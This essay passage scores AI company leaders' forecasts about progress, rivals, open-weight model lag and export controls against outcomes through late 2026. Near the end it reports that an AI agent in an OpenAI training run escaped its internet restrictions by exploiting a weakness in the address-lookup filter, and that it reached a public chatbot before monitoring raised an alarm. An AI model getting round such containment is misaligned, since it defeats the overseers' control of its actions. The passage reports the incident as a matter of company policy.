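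If the critic picks a motive after each miss, the theory can explain eight early misses, eight late ones, or five of each. Because it would fit any record, the fact that it fits the actual one is not evidence for it.

The direction of bias can be specified in advance for some of Amodei's claims but not for others. His general warning about danger reached investors, legislators and possible recruits at once, and because these audiences reward different forecasts, nobody could honestly have settled on one direction of bias before reading it. But before the essay appeared, a critic could have predicted that Anthropic's chief executive would favor duties that Anthropic already met, limits that let it keep its lead, and continued restrictions on chip sales to China. That prediction would have been fairly accurate. It would have been wrong if Amodei had asked for strict liability, under which a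 company pays for harm even when it was not careless. The charge of motivated reasoning therefore has much more content when critics apply it to the details of his proposals than when they apply it to his alarm.

Defenders of the leaders can make the same mistake. If they treat every change of mind as an honest response to new evidence, no change of mind could ever count against a leader. Bengio's followers could likewise treat every reason for staying at a company as an excuse, including the good ones. Whichever explanation is right, a leader's motive for making a forecast doesn't make it false.

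### Facts that would separate the three views

Karpf, Alexander and Bengio have different expectations on at least five points. The table applies their views to company leaders in general. Its entries are inferences from their arguments, since none of the three has published such a list.

| What to look for | If forecasts serve the company (Karpf) | If they are sincere and informed (Alexander) | If insiders understate the danger (Bengio) |
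|---|---|---|---|
| Private estimates beside public ones | Similar if the leader is sincere; calmer in private if the warnings are a sales tactic | Similar | More frightening in private, or less confident that safety work will succeed |
| Response when a rule the leader supported becomes expensive | The leader weakens or abandons it | The leader keeps supporting it | The leader supports it in principle and finds reasons to continue the work |
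| Views after the company gains or loses its lead | They change with the company's position | They change only with the evidence about AI | The case for continuing survives either way |
| Direction of errors in dated forecasts | Towards the company's interest, as fixed in advance | Mixed, and smaller than outsiders' errors | Harm comes sooner or is worse than forecast |
| Views of people who leave and sell their shares | They drop the claims that helped the company | About the same as before | They think the danger greater, or the reasons for continuing weaker |

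Leaders' private estimates can expose pretense, but they are less useful for detecting motivated reasoning, because people who have deceived themselves write the same thing in private as they say in public. For Karpf's version of the charge, better evidence is what leaders do when a rule becomes expensive or their company falls behind. Amodei has so far called for pacing only while his company was ahead, so we don't yet know whether he would still do so if it fell behind.

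People who leave AI companies are the nearest thing to an experiment, because their interests change suddenly while most of what they know stays the same. Those who have spoken out, such as Coxon, Kokotajlo and Benton, still think AI is extremely dangerous, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that such warnings are meant to sell it. They have also become less willing to accept the reasons for continuing to build it, as Bengio would expect. But they may have left because they had already rejected those reasons, and nobody has polled the former employees who haven't spoken out.

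## How leaders' forecasts of AI progress have fared

If leaders' forecasts lean towards their companies' interests, this should be easiest to see in their forecasts of how fast AI will improve. Many of those forecasts can now be checked because their deadlines have passed, and people with no company to promote answered similar questions at about the same time.

### Eighteen months of surprises

The broadest comparison is Benjamin Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, compared several groups' expectations with what happened in the 18 months to October 2026. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, underestimated AI the most. AI researchers did better but still expected too little. Company leaders were mostly too optimistic, but only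 slightly. Todd thinks people would have done pretty well by assuming that what leaders expected in six months would take six to 18 months.

Several of the numbers come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), the Forecasting Research Institute's regular survey of AI scientists, economists, people in the industry and superforecasters. Todd joined the panel in August 2025, so he could also score his own forecasts.

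| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems) | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026, higher than most | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (competitive programming) | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026, well above average | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026; Todd: 6 hours | 3 hours in April 2026 |
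| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

METR's 80 percent time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that a model completes 80 percent of the time.

The largest errors were in forecasts about mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, in about 2054. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reported that the median expert gave a 60 percent chance of AI solving one, or substantially helping to, by 2040. In September 2026 OpenAI announced an AI solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize Problem about the equations of fluid flow. Todd had put the chance at 7 percent by the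 end of 2027.

Two things weaken Todd's conclusion somewhat. He scored forecasts for the end of 2026 in October, when results could already show that a forecast was too low but not yet that it was too high. He acknowledges that his own forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading companies may turn out to be too high. Most of his questions also concern benchmark scores and sales, which both grew quickly, and different questions could have made the skeptics look better.

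Todd also had a position to defend. In March 2025 he argued in an article that there was a significant chance of artificial general intelligence by 2030, and many readers accused him of falling for chief executives' hype. A finding that the executives were nearly right vindicates him too. He does report his own wrong forecasts, which mostly predicted too little progress.

The 18 months also provide fewer independent tests than the table suggests. In early 2025 forecasters couldn't tell whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last. It did, so everyone who had predicted fast progress did well on many questions at once. People inclined to expect fast progress have been badly wrong in other periods. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026) lists a 1970 prediction by Marvin Minsky, a founder of the field, that a machine with average human intelligence was three to eight years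 away.

### Ninety percent of the code

Amodei's forecast about programming is the most disputed of the period. Asked about jobs on March 10, 2025, he described a world in which AI writes 90 percent of the code and said, "I think we'll be there in three to six months" (transcript, Council on Foreign Relations, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, 2025). He added that in twelve months "we may be in a world" where AI writes essentially all of it. Three days later, a photo caption in Fortune (2025) dropped the "may" and had Amodei saying that AI would be writing all code in a year. This made a remark that could hardly be proved wrong into a testable forecast.

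Amodei didn't say whose code he meant. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, written a little over seven months later, evaluated the forecast charitably, for Anthropic alone. It estimated that AI was writing about half of the lines merged into the company's shared code, and that the share would reach 90 percent between 9 and 15 months after the forecast. By May 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Claude was writing more than 80 percent, up from the low single digits when Anthropic launched its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025.

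The forecast failed on a pass-or-fail count, because the share was still far below 90 percent, even at Anthropic, when the six months ended in September 2025.

The same forecast looks better when scored by timing. A company that had passed 90 percent by May 2026 would probably have announced that figure instead of "more than 80", so the forecast was at least eight months too early. If the share kept rising by about four points a month, as it had since Redwood's estimate, it reached 90 percent around July 2026. That would be ten months after the deadline and 16 months after Amodei spoke, just within Todd's 18 months. The error is probably larger for programmers in general.

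Redwood also scored the forecast as a probability. It interpreted Amodei as giving roughly a 65 percent chance of success within six months, and so a 35 percent chance of failure. A skeptic who had given failure 75 percent would have assigned slightly more than twice as much probability to the actual outcome, which was failure. Each doubling counts as one "bit", and Redwood's author, who had expected the forecast to fail, estimated beating Amodei by slightly more than one bit. Amodei could make up that small difference with one good forecast.

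A scorer could have set *d*, the direction of the forecaster's interest, beforehand. Anthropic had started selling a coding agent the month before the forecast, so it stood to gain if people expected AI to take over programming soon. With *d* at +1, the score is at least +8.

Amodei's later statements are better evidence of bias than the forecast, because they were about the present and someone at Anthropic could have checked them. In September 2025 he said that Claude wrote "70, 80, 90%" of the code at Anthropic. The next month, in a conversation with Marc Benioff of the software company Salesforce, he called his prediction "absolutely true" within Anthropic. When Benioff asked whether he meant 90 percent of all its code, Amodei narrowed the claim to "many teams". Redwood's estimate of one half rests partly on private conversations that others can't check, and Redwood noted that the share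 comes closer to 90 percent if throwaway scripts count as code. Someone who wanted to have been right could sincerely choose that wider count, but someone who was deliberately exaggerating could use it too.

### Other forecasts with dates

Musk made a bolder forecast in 2024, the year after he founded an AI company: "AI will probably be smarter than any single human next year." The blogger jessicata, who collects and grades AI predictions every year, judged it mostly false but noted that AI's uneven abilities make it hard to grade. In 2025 Musk moved the date, saying superintelligence might come that year and, if not, "next year for sure". The deadline for that forecast is December 31, 2026, and because he said "for sure", it is one of the few forecasts by a leader that can be proven clearly wrong.

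Altman was more careful, writing in January 2025 that the first AI agents "may" join the workforce that year and materially change what companies produce. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks this as a miss. But if Redwood was right about Anthropic's code, agents had changed the output of at least one company by October 2025, and Altman's forecast needed little more than that to come true. Readers who took him to mean agents working in ordinary offices would agree that it missed.

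In October 2025 Altman said OpenAI had an internal goal of having an automated AI research intern by September 2026, but might totally fail to reach it. There is no agreed test for what counts as an "intern", but the date looks about right. That September, Campbell (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* that Claude, made by OpenAI's rival Anthropic, was by Anthropic's own measure already doing more than most interns do.

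Anthropic's most ambitious forecast cannot yet be judged. In March 2025 it told the White House that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. It meant systems that match Nobel Prize winners across most disciplines, use any interface available to a person working at a computer, reason independently through tasks lasting hours, days or weeks, and interact with the physical world. A reader of jessicata's list pointed out that the forecast is less ambitious than it sounds, because Nobel-winning work takes years.

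In the same month Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that models as intelligent as Nobel Prize winners would arrive in two, three or "maybe four years", and said he was 70 or 80 percent confident. Anthropic had therefore given two dates for nearly the same thing, which lets critics judge it by the earlier date and admirers by the later one. Redwood worried in 2025 that the company would be slow to admit it if the earlier date proved wrong. Fortune (2026) reported that Amodei made another forecast about programming at Davos in January 2026, saying AI might be six to twelve months from doing most or all of software engineering from start to finish.

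Some leaders' forecasts came true, and at least one was much too slow. In 2023 Amodei said that within two or three years a model might pass for a generally well-educated human in an hour's conversation, and one did. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who invests in AI companies, said in 2025 that world-class AI mathematicians were likely within a year. The AI critic Gary Marcus called this forecast "pure fantasy", but Todd credits Schmidt as one of the few people who saw the progress coming. OpenAI was more cautious, expecting AI to make "very small discoveries" in 2026 and saying it was "pretty confident" of more significant ones in 2028 and beyond. Todd reports that AI had already solved hundreds of important open problems in mathematics by October 2026.

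All these speakers benefited when people expected fast progress, so *d* is +1 for every forecast and the score is the number of months by which the forecast was too early.

| Forecast | Deadline | Score in months |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei (2023): a model that seems like a well-educated human | August 2026 | 0 |
| Musk (2024): AI smarter than any single human | End of 2025 | At least +8 |
| Altman (January 2025): first agents join the workforce | End of 2025 | 0 for programming; at least +9 for the wider economy |
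| Amodei (March 2025): AI writes 90% of code | September 2025 | At least +8 |
| Anthropic (March 2025): powerful AI | Early 2027 | Open |
| Schmidt (2025): world-class AI mathematicians | Mid-2026 | About 0 |
| Altman (October 2025): AI research intern | September 2026 | About 0 on a loose definition |
| OpenAI (2025): more significant discoveries | 2028 | About −15 |

The score for Musk assumes that AI still fell short of his forecast in September 2026, when Claude led only about a quarter of Anthropic's research. An average of the scores would mean little, because these are well-known forecasts that were not selected by a rule fixed in advance.

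### Why the scorecards disagree

As of August 2026, AI Forecast Ledger had settled five forecasts and found that one had come true. This result and Todd's finding that leaders were only slightly early can both be right. If all of a leader's six-month forecasts came true in the seventh month, they would be only a month early, but the ledger would record a success rate of zero.

The ledger's five resolved forecasts are also weaker evidence about company leaders than the headline figure suggests, because only three came from company leaders. Those were by Amodei, Musk and Altman, and the ledger marks all three as missed. The other two were a failed 2016 forecast by Geoffrey Hinton and the ledger's one success, Eliezer Yudkowsky's bet that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. By its own description, the site logs "the loudest public predictions about AI",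 and such predictions tend to be extreme. When AI Forecast Ledger updated its record in September, six more forecasts were still open, and half of them were on track.

Other collections are more lopsided. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions accepts only forecasts that have failed or are still open. When jessicata graded forecasts about 2025, she found that most had overestimated progress, but she warned that people who make striking predictions about the near future tend to be those who expect rapid progress.

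LEAP avoids that problem by asking everyone on the panel the same questions. Company leaders choose what to predict, when to predict it and how vague to be. Todd's comparison of the two groups is therefore between answers to set questions and remarks volunteered in interviews.

Leaders judge their own forecasts more leniently than any of these scorers do. In a 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Amodei said the technology had gone about as he expected, with "plus or minus a year or two here and there". That margin would be impressively accurate for a forecast spanning a decade, but it would excuse almost any miss in a forecast with a six-month deadline.

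### Jobs and money

Some of these verdicts are misleading because they use AI's effect on employment to measure what it can do. Hinton said in 2016 that deep learning would obviously do better than radiologists within five years, and that hospitals should stop training them. The ledger's verdict is based on the number of radiologists in the United States, which rose 17.3 percent between 2014 and 2023. That increase is a good reason to reject his advice about training, but it doesn't show how well software reads scans.

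Amodei's coding forecast has the same ambiguity. He made it while talking about jobs, but he also said that programmers would still have to decide what a program should do and whether its design was secure, and that they would be more productive as long as such tasks remained. He thought AI would eventually take over those tasks too, but didn't say when. In May 2025 he made a related forecast, that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs within one to five years, which cannot be proved wrong before 2030.

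The amount of code AI writes is a poor measure of its effect on work. Michigan Public's *Tech CEOs say the era of 'code by AI' is here* (2025) reported that some software engineers were already skeptical. Redwood guessed that engineers at a company where AI wrote 90 percent of the code would be less than twice as productive, partly because AI makes it easy to produce code of little value. *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that Anthropic's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. This doesn't refute Redwood's guess, because it measures the quantity of code, not its usefulness.

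Todd and most other forecasters expected AI to have no large effect on employment or economic growth by now, and Todd says it has had none. But revenue has exceeded even enthusiasts' expectations. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI advances extremely fast, had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026. Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. AI sales are evidently growing much faster than AI's effect on national statistics, so a leader may forecast sales correctly and still misjudge the effect on jobs.

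### Whether the errors show bias

The leaders' dates were too early, but most outsiders underestimated the speed of AI progress, and by a wider margin. This contradicts the idea that leaders exaggerate while disinterested experts forecast accurately.

Leaders can be closer to the truth than outsiders and still be biased. Suppose outsiders expected a milestone in 36 months, a leader expected it in six, and it took 12. Someone who had seen the same unreleased models but held no shares in the company might have predicted 12. In that case, the leader's bias would be six months.

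Daniel Kokotajlo may come closest to being such a person. He risked his OpenAI shares to be free to criticize the company, and later led the writing of *AI 2027*. Todd ranks it among the most accurate forecasts and reports that events have moved 70 to 90 percent as fast as in the scenario. At that pace, something it placed a year away would take 13 to 17 months. Kokotajlo was therefore somewhat early, as the company leaders were, even though he had no company to promote. Todd notes that the scenario described what its authors thought most likely, and that their median dates were later.

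An earlier survey also suggests that belief matters more than ownership. Around the start of 2025, 421 people recruited largely through the newsletter and social media account of a group called AI Digest made predictions for the end of that year. Most had some experience in AI, and half expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Epoch AI, a research group, compared their median forecasts with the results:

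| Measure | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (machine learning research tasks) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

These forecasters overestimated progress on only one of the five benchmarks, the one for software engineering. They had far less to gain than Amodei but were also too optimistic about coding that year, so his error is weaker evidence that Anthropic's interests influenced him. Leaders with similar interests also disagreed. A month after Amodei spoke, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg predicted that AI would do "maybe half" of the development on one project within a year.

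The survey also raises doubts about how much inside knowledge helped. Its participants did well without access to unreleased models, perhaps because they were willing to assume that recent trends would continue. Amodei gave the same reason for his confidence in 2025, and Todd blames several of his own misses on hedging between the faster recent trend and the slower one before it. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, a review of a tournament that began in 2022, individual superforecasters and experts failed to beat a rule that extended the current trend and used no inside information. The rule had an advantage, however, because many questions concerned things that change slowly.

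Outsiders' forecasts have since moved towards the leaders'. LEAP's *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* found in the spring of 2026 that experts and superforecasters both expected more from AI than they had nine months earlier. This shift would be expected if leaders had been better informed or quicker to trust the trend, but it doesn't show what they would have predicted if they had owned no shares.

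## What leaders have predicted about their rivals

Forecasts about competitors are harder to score than forecasts of progress, because which forecast benefits the company depends more on the audience. Investors like to hear that rivals are far behind and will stay there, since a company with close competitors has to share its customers or cut its prices. Lawmakers have more reason to offer electricity, contracts or lighter rules if a rival, especially a foreign one, is about to catch up.

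### What investors and lawmakers heard

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a free open-weight model that could reason through problems almost as well as OpenAI's best. American technology shares fell sharply on January 27. Altman praised R1 on X that day and added that OpenAI would "obviously deliver much better models". Six weeks later OpenAI sent the White House proposals for a national AI plan, including protection from state AI laws and freedom to train models on copyrighted work. OpenAI wrote in the same document that America's lead over China was "not wide and is narrowing". By the end of March it had announced a deal to raise up to $40 billion.

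Nvidia made a similar pair of statements within three weeks. On November 5, 2025, the Financial Times quoted its chief executive, Jensen Huang, as saying that China would win the AI race. Nvidia then issued a softer statement in which he said China was "nanoseconds behind America in AI". Huang wanted Washington to let Nvidia sell more chips in China. Later that month, Nvidia's shares fell on a report that Meta might buy AI chips from Google, and Nvidia said it was "a generation ahead of the industry".

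| Company | Date | Main audience | Claim about rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | January 27, 2025 | The public, including nervous investors | OpenAI will "obviously" build much better models than DeepSeek's |
| OpenAI | March 13, 2025 | The White House | America's lead is small and shrinking |
| Nvidia | November 5, 2025 | Washington | China is "nanoseconds behind" in AI |
| Nvidia | November 25, 2025 | Investors | Nvidia's chips are a generation ahead |

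The statements in each pair don't contradict each other. A company can have a small lead and still expect to keep it, and Nvidia was talking about Chinese AI in one case and competing chips in the other. Each company chose the true or arguable point that suited the occasion, which is hard to distinguish from ordinary tact. Altman also made the less flattering statement publicly. On January 31, 2025, he told Reddit users that OpenAI would keep "less of a lead" than in previous years, which can't have helped him raise money. VandeHei says many of Altman's former colleagues complain that he tells different people different things, but that complaint is about private conversations, and his public remarks about DeepSeek don't support it very well.

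Private pitches to investors would be a better place to look, but few become public. TechCrunch obtained one, a 2023 presentation in which Anthropic predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". That prediction would appeal to someone buying a share of one of those companies, but a senator might have seen it as a reason to involve the antitrust authorities.

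### How far behind the rivals are

Scoring claims like these requires measuring the gap between open-weight and closed models. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured it in days. He took each open-weight model's score on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis and found the first day when a publicly available closed model had scored as high. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind. Amazon's Ergo, the best American one, was 177 days behind.

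Other researchers find longer gaps. Epoch AI uses its own general index and averages over the year. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* and the British government give separate estimates for cybersecurity alone. The government's July figure appears in the AI Security Institute's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). An undated analysis, *How far behind are open models?*, used 17 benchmarks and separated those with public questions from those with secret ones.

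| Source | What it compares | Gap between open-weight and closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General ability, December 2026 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | General ability, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| AI Security Institute | Offensive cybersecurity, July 2026 | 4–7 months |
| Barry | Cybersecurity, October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Nine public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
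| *How far behind are open models?* | Eight private benchmarks | 8–10 months |

The estimates differ partly because they were made at different times. The lag grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model comes out. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on November 4, and the lag grew over the following month even though the model hadn't changed. Barry's figure dates from October, before those weights were available, and describes a different Chinese model, GLM-5.3.

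The choice of test also matters, because a model that has caught up in general may still be weak at breaking into computers. Public benchmarks overstate the ability of models trained on their questions, whether deliberately or because copies are widespread online. This may be why open-weight models appear four months further behind on secret benchmarks. Old benchmarks can mislead in the other direction. Raschka puts Meta's Llama 3.1 405B 71 days behind the closed models when it came out in July 2024. But SemiAnalysis, a research firm that scores each period's models on that period's tests, found that open models closed the gap with GPT-3.5 Turbo only with this release, more than a year after OpenAI launched that model.

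A company that wanted Kimi K3.1 Pro to look close to the leading models could also quote its rank. Willison (2026) reported in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that in October the model scored 55 on another Artificial Analysis index, behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 and ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 53. So that autumn, a chipmaker seeking permission to sell to China could have cited a respectable source for calling a Chinese model the second best in the world, and an American developer seeking investors could have cited one for saying that open models were eight to ten months behind.

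People may not notice that they are choosing a measure this way, since each measure has something in its favor. The remedy, as with choosing which forecasts to score, is to pick the measure before looking at the results. It also helps to check what the measure compares. All these figures compare open-weight models with closed ones, which isn't the same as comparing China with America, since Ergo is American. They also leave out unreleased models, and Raschka notes that the laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private.

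A lawmaker also can't judge how dangerous the trailing model is from a gap in months. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that GLM-5.3, the model that was six or seven months behind, built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each.

### Scoring the forecasts

In June 2023 an investor in New Delhi asked Altman whether three smart Indian engineers with $10 million could build a substantial model. Altman replied that it was "totally hopeless" to compete with OpenAI at training such models, and that it was the investor's job to try anyway. He said he believed both. OpenAI stood to gain from discouraging competitors, though Altman came close to admitting this when he described his answer as what OpenAI was going to tell people.

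Taken literally, Altman's forecast has held up. DeepSeek said the final training run of its V3 model cost under $6 million, but that figure left out earlier research and the cost of owning the hardware, and DeepSeek employed far more than three people. The forecast did badly as a prediction about outsiders in general, since V3 matched OpenAI's GPT-4o on SemiAnalysis's scores in December 2024, 18 months after Altman spoke.

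A month before his visit, someone had leaked a Google engineer's memo titled *We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI*. A moat is a lasting advantage over competitors. The engineer thought that open models were closing the gap "astonishingly quickly" and that customers wouldn't pay for a restricted model when free ones were about as good. The engineer was writing for colleagues, and Google would have wanted investors to hear the opposite, so the memo is a better guide to sincere opinion inside a large company than most public remarks. But it was one employee's opinion, and the engineer was also trying to win an argument about what Google should do.

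The memo was too early about quality. Two months later Meta released Llama 2, whose largest version SemiAnalysis scores at 39.9, compared with 75.7 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. The engineer also thought that giant models were slowing Google down, but Kimi K3.1 Pro has 3 trillion parameters, according to *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026). And customers did pay, as OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue shows. But the memo was right that a lead in quality doesn't last. So far, every closed model has had an open-weight equal within a year or so. That record counts against the forecast in Anthropic's 2023 pitch, but the forecast concerns the models that come after those of 2026, so it can't be judged yet. On Raschka's figures, the lag at release fell from 130 days for DeepSeek's R1 to 95 for Kimi K3 and 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro, whereas it would have to grow for a company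 to become uncatchable.

Musk's forecast about his own company, xAI, is easier to judge. In July 2024 he said its new computing cluster would help it train the world's most powerful AI "by every metric" by December. xAI was raising money that year and closed a $6 billion round in December. The model, Grok 3, came out in February 2025, two months later than he had predicted, and led some public rankings but not every metric.

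In his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei judged DeepSeek's V3 to be close to American models seven to ten months older. His incentives were mixed. Anthropic was about to raise $3.5 billion, so it helped if DeepSeek looked unremarkable, but he was also arguing for tighter controls on chip sales, which required DeepSeek to look threatening. Describing DeepSeek as behind now but possibly equal in the future served both aims.

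Amodei's estimate for V3 was sound. OpenAI had released GPT-4o seven months before V3 matched it. R1, the model that had frightened investors, was only about four months behind by Raschka's count. Amodei gave R1 less weight because he thought V3 contained the real engineering advance. He also thought that several companies could make good reasoning models only because the technique was new, and that this would "rapidly cease to be true". *How far behind are open models?* gives this prediction some support, since it finds that the gap was smallest around the time of R1. Raschka's index counts against it, because it puts the newest Chinese model closer than R1 was.

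The same disagreement applies to OpenAI's statement to the White House that the lead was narrowing. Raschka's figures support the statement, as does the AI Security Institute's finding that the cybersecurity gap shrank from 6–10 months for most of 2025 to 4–7 months by July 2026.

Hassabis's estimate came closest to the measured gap. In January 2026 he told CNBC that Chinese models might be only "a matter of months" behind, nearer than he would have thought a year or two earlier. Epoch AI's average for the year is four months. He added that Chinese companies had not yet shown that they could innovate beyond the frontier, which shifts the comparison to a gap that, unlike a lag in months, people mostly can't measure.

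| Forecast | Answer that would have paid the speaker | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Google engineer (May 2023): no lasting advantage | For Google, the opposite | Right that leads are short; wrong about what customers would pay for |
| Altman (June 2023): hopeless for small teams | Hopeless | Right for three people with $10 million; wrong for outsiders in general |
| Anthropic (2023): leaders will be uncatchable | Uncatchable | Not yet due; the trend is against it |
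| Musk (July 2024): xAI ahead on every metric by December | Ahead | Missed |
| Amodei (January 2025): DeepSeek seven to ten months behind | Far behind for investors, close for lawmakers | Right for V3; too long for R1 |
| OpenAI (March 2025): America's lead is narrowing | Narrowing | Right on most measures |
| Hassabis (January 2026): a matter of months | Far behind for investors, close for lawmakers | Right |

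The two clearest misses both served the speaker's interests, and the most accurate forecasts came from people with conflicting incentives. But seven forecasts are too few to support a general rule, and all of them are well known. The vague ones were also easier to get right, since "a matter of months" would have been correct at two months or at ten.

### Export controls

Amodei and Huang made opposite predictions about American limits on selling advanced chips to China, and each predicted what would help his company.

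Huang told the Financial Times in May 2023 that if China could not buy American chips, it would build its own. Two years later, in Taipei, he called the export controls "a failure" and said they had given Chinese companies the energy and government support to develop faster. He said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 percent to 50. That fall shows that Nvidia lost business, but it is not evidence that the controls failed, because they were meant to stop Nvidia selling chips to China.

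In January 2025, Amodei wrote that AI smarter than almost all people at almost everything would need millions of chips and would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. He predicted that if well-enforced export controls kept those chips out of China, only America and its allies would have such AI, at least for a while, and that otherwise China would have it too.

By late 2026 Huang and Amodei each had some evidence for their predictions. China did build its own chips, as Huang said it would. But Bogaart and colleagues report that 72 percent of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, so China has not made up the shortfall. Chinese developers have nevertheless stayed within a few months of the leaders with a fraction of the chips. This might mean that chips matter less than Amodei thought, or that Chinese companies rent computers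 abroad or learn from American models after their release.

None of this settles the dispute, because nobody can observe how large the gap would have been without the controls. If it is three months with them, Amodei can say that it would otherwise have been zero. Huang can say that it would have been six months, because Chinese companies would have kept buying from Nvidia and had less reason to develop alternatives. If the gap had been a year, Amodei could have credited the controls and Huang could have said that the damage was still to come.

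Both forecasts are also hard to disprove, because a supporter of the controls can blame a bad result on loopholes and an opponent can blame it on whatever restrictions remained. Amodei's forecast depends on the controls being "well-enforced", and enforcement is never perfect. The rules also kept changing. In April 2025 the US government stopped Nvidia from selling China the H20, a chip designed to comply with earlier limits, and it reversed the decision that summer.

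Either man could make his view testable by publishing two numbers before the rules next change: the gap he expects if the controls tighten and the gap he expects if they loosen. Only one could be checked, but publishing both would make it harder for him to fit any outcome to his view afterwards. Forecasts of intermediate steps, such as how many advanced chips China will make next year, would be even better, because checking them doesn't require guessing what would have happened under different rules.

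### Whether rivals would slow down

The forecast about rivals that excuses the most is that they won't slow down, so a careful company can't either. Coxon said his former colleagues relied on this forecast. It benefits whoever makes it, because it lets them treat continuing as a duty. Events in the autumn of 2026 partly tested the forecast.

Amodei published his call for pacing at 10 a.m. on September 12. According to Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, Musk wrote "Dario is right" an hour later, Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m. that "we need to pace the frontier", and Hassabis said at 7 p.m. that the direction was correct, though the details needed work. A prediction that rivals would refuse even to discuss slowing down would therefore have been wrong within nine hours.

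Other companies did refuse. *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Zuckerberg said each company already had the responsibility and the incentive to train its models safely at its own pace. Huang said that market forces were enough and that "we don't need any new laws". Refusal suited Nvidia, which sells more chips when developers race. It probably suited Meta too, because a company that is behind has more to lose from a limit on speed, although Musk took the other side and his company was also behind.

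The others gave up very little by agreeing that day. Musk has the weakest claim to be believed on his word alone, since he signed the 2023 open letter asking for a six-month pause about two weeks after incorporating xAI. In 2026 he proposed that competitors get a week or two to examine each other's new models. That might well catch problems, and it would also give every company an early look at the leaders' models. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, the whole thing was a bid for regulatory capture or an election-season stunt.

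OpenAI could say that it had already begun to slow down. On August 18, nearly four weeks before Amodei's essay, the company cited the attack on Hugging Face and early evidence that its Astra model might have reached OpenAI's "critical" level of cybersecurity ability in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. It was slowing both development and release, as Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model*. This slowdown is evidence against the claim that a company can't slow down alone.

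OpenAI went further after an AI agent in a training run got round its internet restrictions on September 20 and reached a public chatbot. 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a Chinese newspaper report, describes how the agent used a weakness in the filter on internet address lookups after failing to open a search engine. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and human reviewers received it three minutes later and stepped in. The company then stopped training its most capable models, evaluating them and running them with tools, as IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) confirms. ChatGPT and the service for outside programmers kept running. OpenAI said it would not restart the run in which the agent escaped.

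OpenAI, a leading company, stopped training its most capable models although no agreement bound anyone else to do the same. It says the pause hurt its competitive position. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reported on September 11 that OpenAI was so short of computing capacity that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. If some of the idle training computers could serve customers, the pause hurt OpenAI less than it appeared to. The pause shows that a company can stop alone after an accident, but it is weak evidence about whether a company would stop for six months when nothing had gone wrong.

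Altman was less sure of his rivals in private than in public. *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies* (Oreskovic, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that he told staff that week it was unclear whether all the other companies would agree to a joint pause. When Fortune asked him on September 11 why the heads of the companies didn't meet and make a plan, he said, "I think that will happen," but gave no date. On November 30, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, he and Brockman were still offering a starting point for shared standards.

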